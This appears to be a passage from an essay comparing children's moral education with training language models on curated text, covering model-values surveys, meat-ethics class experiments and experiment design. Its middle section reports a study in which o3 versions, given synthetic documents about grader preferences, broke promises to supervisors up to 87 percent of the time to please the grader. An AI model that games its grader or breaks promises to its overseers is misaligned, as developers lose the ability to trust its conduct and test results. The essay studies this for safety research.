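A pupil can ignore a story, but ordinary pretraining adjusts a model to predict every token. Of the five steps from encountering an example to lasting good conduct, pretraining therefore ensures the first and much of the second. If four in five learners got past each of the five steps, about a third would end up behaving better (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If all learners got past the first two, about half would (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This is a reason to expect curated text to improve models' conduct more than children's.

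However, predicting how a good character would behave is different from acting as that character. GPT-5.2 answered Tice's questions well or badly depending on whether its instructions cast it as an honest assistant or a misaligned AI. The developer has to influence which character the model plays in use, and adding more good characters to its training data may not be enough.

A child can play a convincing villain in a school play and still be herself afterwards. It is less clear what character a language model returns to after playing a role.

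There is some evidence that models have stable tendencies of their own. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with survey responses from about 95,000 people. A model's answers often shifted with small changes in wording, but they varied around a stable center. Most models' values were further from the nearest country's than any two countries' values were from each other.

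Survey answers are self-reports, so they don't show how a model would act. But the result is a reason not to treat a model as a typical pupil. It also means a test with only one wording can make a model look better or worse than it usually is.

### Classmates, teachers and graders

Good examples compete with other influences on a learner. A pupil who admires an honest hero may also want good marks and popular friends. Hartshorne and May's class averages suggested that classmates or teachers influenced conduct. A model has no classmates during pretraining, but reinforcement learning later rewards it for satisfying a grader, the automated process that scores its work.

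*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to please the grader rather than do what their developers want. These two aims are hard to tell apart because both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so high scores on an ordinary test can't show which aim a model has.

The researchers used synthetic documents to separate what the grader rewarded from what OpenAI's leaders preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the claims into training because a model that reads them in its instructions may respond as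 if it were being tested.

They did this with two versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, one from early and one from late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, documents say grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

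The late version followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely. In coding style tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties.

The documents for the copy with the 9 percent figure said that OpenAI's leaders preferred the finished task, and the copy apparently kept most of its promises because it had learned that honesty would earn a reward. A researcher who saw only that copy might wrongly think that the documents had taught it to value honesty. Documents can therefore improve conduct by changing what a model believes about its incentives, like a story that teaches a child that confessing gets you out of trouble.

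In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises to well below the original. The researchers suspect that the documents simply made honesty more prominent, much as OpenAI suggested in its follow-up to *Alignment Pretraining*.

The strength of the trend varied between tests, and these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that finished assistants behave this way. But it shows how later training could undermine a lesson unnoticed, because the model might still behave well in tests after its good conduct had come to depend on its prediction of what the grader would prefer.

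Pupils keep changing after a program ends, so researchers need to test them again months later. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so the equivalent of a two-year follow-up is a test after the last stage of training.

### Arguments about eating meat

People sometimes act on arguments. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. About half had a class on the ethics of eating meat. They read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an 11-minute film that included footage from factory farms. The others had a similar class on charitable giving.

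The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that excluded many snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent after the class on meat. It stayed at 52 percent among the students who had discussed charity.

Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would make no detectable difference to purchases. He had earlier found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures such as donating to charity and returning library books. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), he had also reviewed the few existing experiments and found no overall effect on conduct, though the research was too limited for a firm conclusion. His co-authors did expect an effect, and because the team disagreed, the result is harder to dismiss as what they all wanted to find.

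The study still has weaknesses. The assignment was only roughly random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. Among students who used a $10 campus restaurant voucher from the researchers, only 10 percent in each group chose a meal without meat. Students who called factory-farmed meat unethical bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13). The class on charity may have backfired, since its students were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending on luxuries.

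In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment after registering their main hypotheses. This time they showed the film in about half the discussions, and not all the assistants were vegetarians. They had receipts for only 113 students, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the courses.

Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, came closer to testing exposure alone. They randomly gave 685 students either a pamphlet against factory farming or one about cruel dog breeders, then tracked about 200,000 meals. They could rule out an average reduction in meat consumption of 1.9 percentage points or more. Small effects in some groups disappeared after two months.

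| Experiment | What students received | Purchases with meat, before → after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, 2020 | Reading, discussion, optional film | 52% → 45% | 52% → 52% |
| Class, 2021 | Reading, discussion, film | 51% → 37% | 52% → 53% |
| Class, 2021 | Reading, discussion | 50% → 47% | 52% → 53% |
| Pamphlet, 2021 | A pamphlet to read alone | No significant overall change | Pamphlet on dog breeders |

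The figures for the classes cover purchases of at least $4.99. Without the film, the drop in these purchases was not significant, though the drop across all purchases, from 30 to 25 percent, was barely significant. The film may therefore account for much of the classes' effect, although each group had fewer than 60 students. The film had no detectable extra effect on students' opinions or their willingness to give up meat for a day, so a researcher using only questionnaires would have missed any effect it had on purchases.

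A class also seems to do more than a pamphlet, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. Students probably pay more attention to assigned reading than to something a stranger hands them between lectures.

These effects are unusual for research on meat eating. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, found an average effect of 0.07 across 41 rigorous studies. In an analysis that allowed for differences between students, the 2020 class multiplied the odds that a purchase contained meat by 0.72. A standard conversion gives

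d ≈ ln(1/0.72) × √3/π ≈ 0.18

This is more than twice the average, though still small. When the meta-analysis added 22 studies that narrowly missed its standards, the average rose to 0.20, which suggests that weaker designs had inflated earlier estimates.

The ethics classes make it plausible that reasons can change conduct, as Anthropic's experiments suggest for models. But both kinds of study combined reasons with other influences. The students also met vegetarian teachers and saw upsetting footage, while Anthropic's better training answers showed both better conduct and fuller reasoning.

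### Designing a better experiment

Many of the precautions that researchers use with students would also improve experiments on training data. The most important is to test behavior in settings unlike the training text. New dilemmas in the same two-option format, like the held-out questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, are still close to the training material. A better test would change the task as well as the subject. For example, a model trained on stories about AIs that accept being shut down could be tested on whether it admits its own bookkeeping mistake when it discovers one while working as an agent. Admitting the mistake should carry a penalty, such as failing the task, and the researchers should describe the situation in many different ways.

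Researchers should train the comparison model on text of equal quality with a neutral lesson. Haile's pamphlet on dog breeders is a useful precedent because it was also about cruelty to animals but didn't mention food. OpenAI's follow-up lacked such a control, but Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook on careful work came close. Training another model on text with the opposite lesson would help show whether the examples have to be good or only have to mention the subject.

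Researchers should also choose their main outcomes before they see any results. In 2020, Schwitzgebel and colleagues couldn't register their analysis of the receipts because they didn't know what the data would look like. They fixed this in the second study. Haile and colleagues had planned to analyze men and women separately, but the pattern they found surprised them, and they doubted that another study would reproduce it. Planning an analysis makes its results easier to judge, but the results still need replication.

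People outside the company should write the final tests without seeing the training documents. Positive Action looked much better in its own team's evaluation than in the federal one. A developer who writes both the documents and the tests could unintentionally make them resemble each other.

Repeated training runs matter more than they might seem to. Most of the AI experiments trained one model of each kind and asked it many questions. This is like comparing two schools with thousands of pupils in each, because more questions reveal little about how another training run would have turned out. Suppose that chance differences between runs, such as the order of the documents, have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one run of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is at least

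1.96 × 5 × √2 ≈ 14 percentage points

Five runs of each kind would reduce this margin to about 6 points. The fall from 45 to 9 percent in *Alignment Pretraining* would easily exceed even the larger margin. The paper also reports a puzzling result: after post-training, a model trained on accounts of misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered one, at 27 percent against 35. That 8-point difference would fall within the larger margin. Ten runs would cost about $350,000, at about $35,000 each, but researchers could spend less by repeating only the last stage of training.

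Researchers should measure conduct after all later training, including any reinforcement learning. Even harmless training on other subjects weakened earlier lessons in two of the experiments, and reinforcement learning with a flawed grader could do more damage. Researchers could then repeat Højmark's test on the finished model, using documents to tell one copy that the grader rewards honesty and another that it rewards finishing the task by any means. If the model had come to value honesty for its own sake, both copies should keep their promises about equally often.
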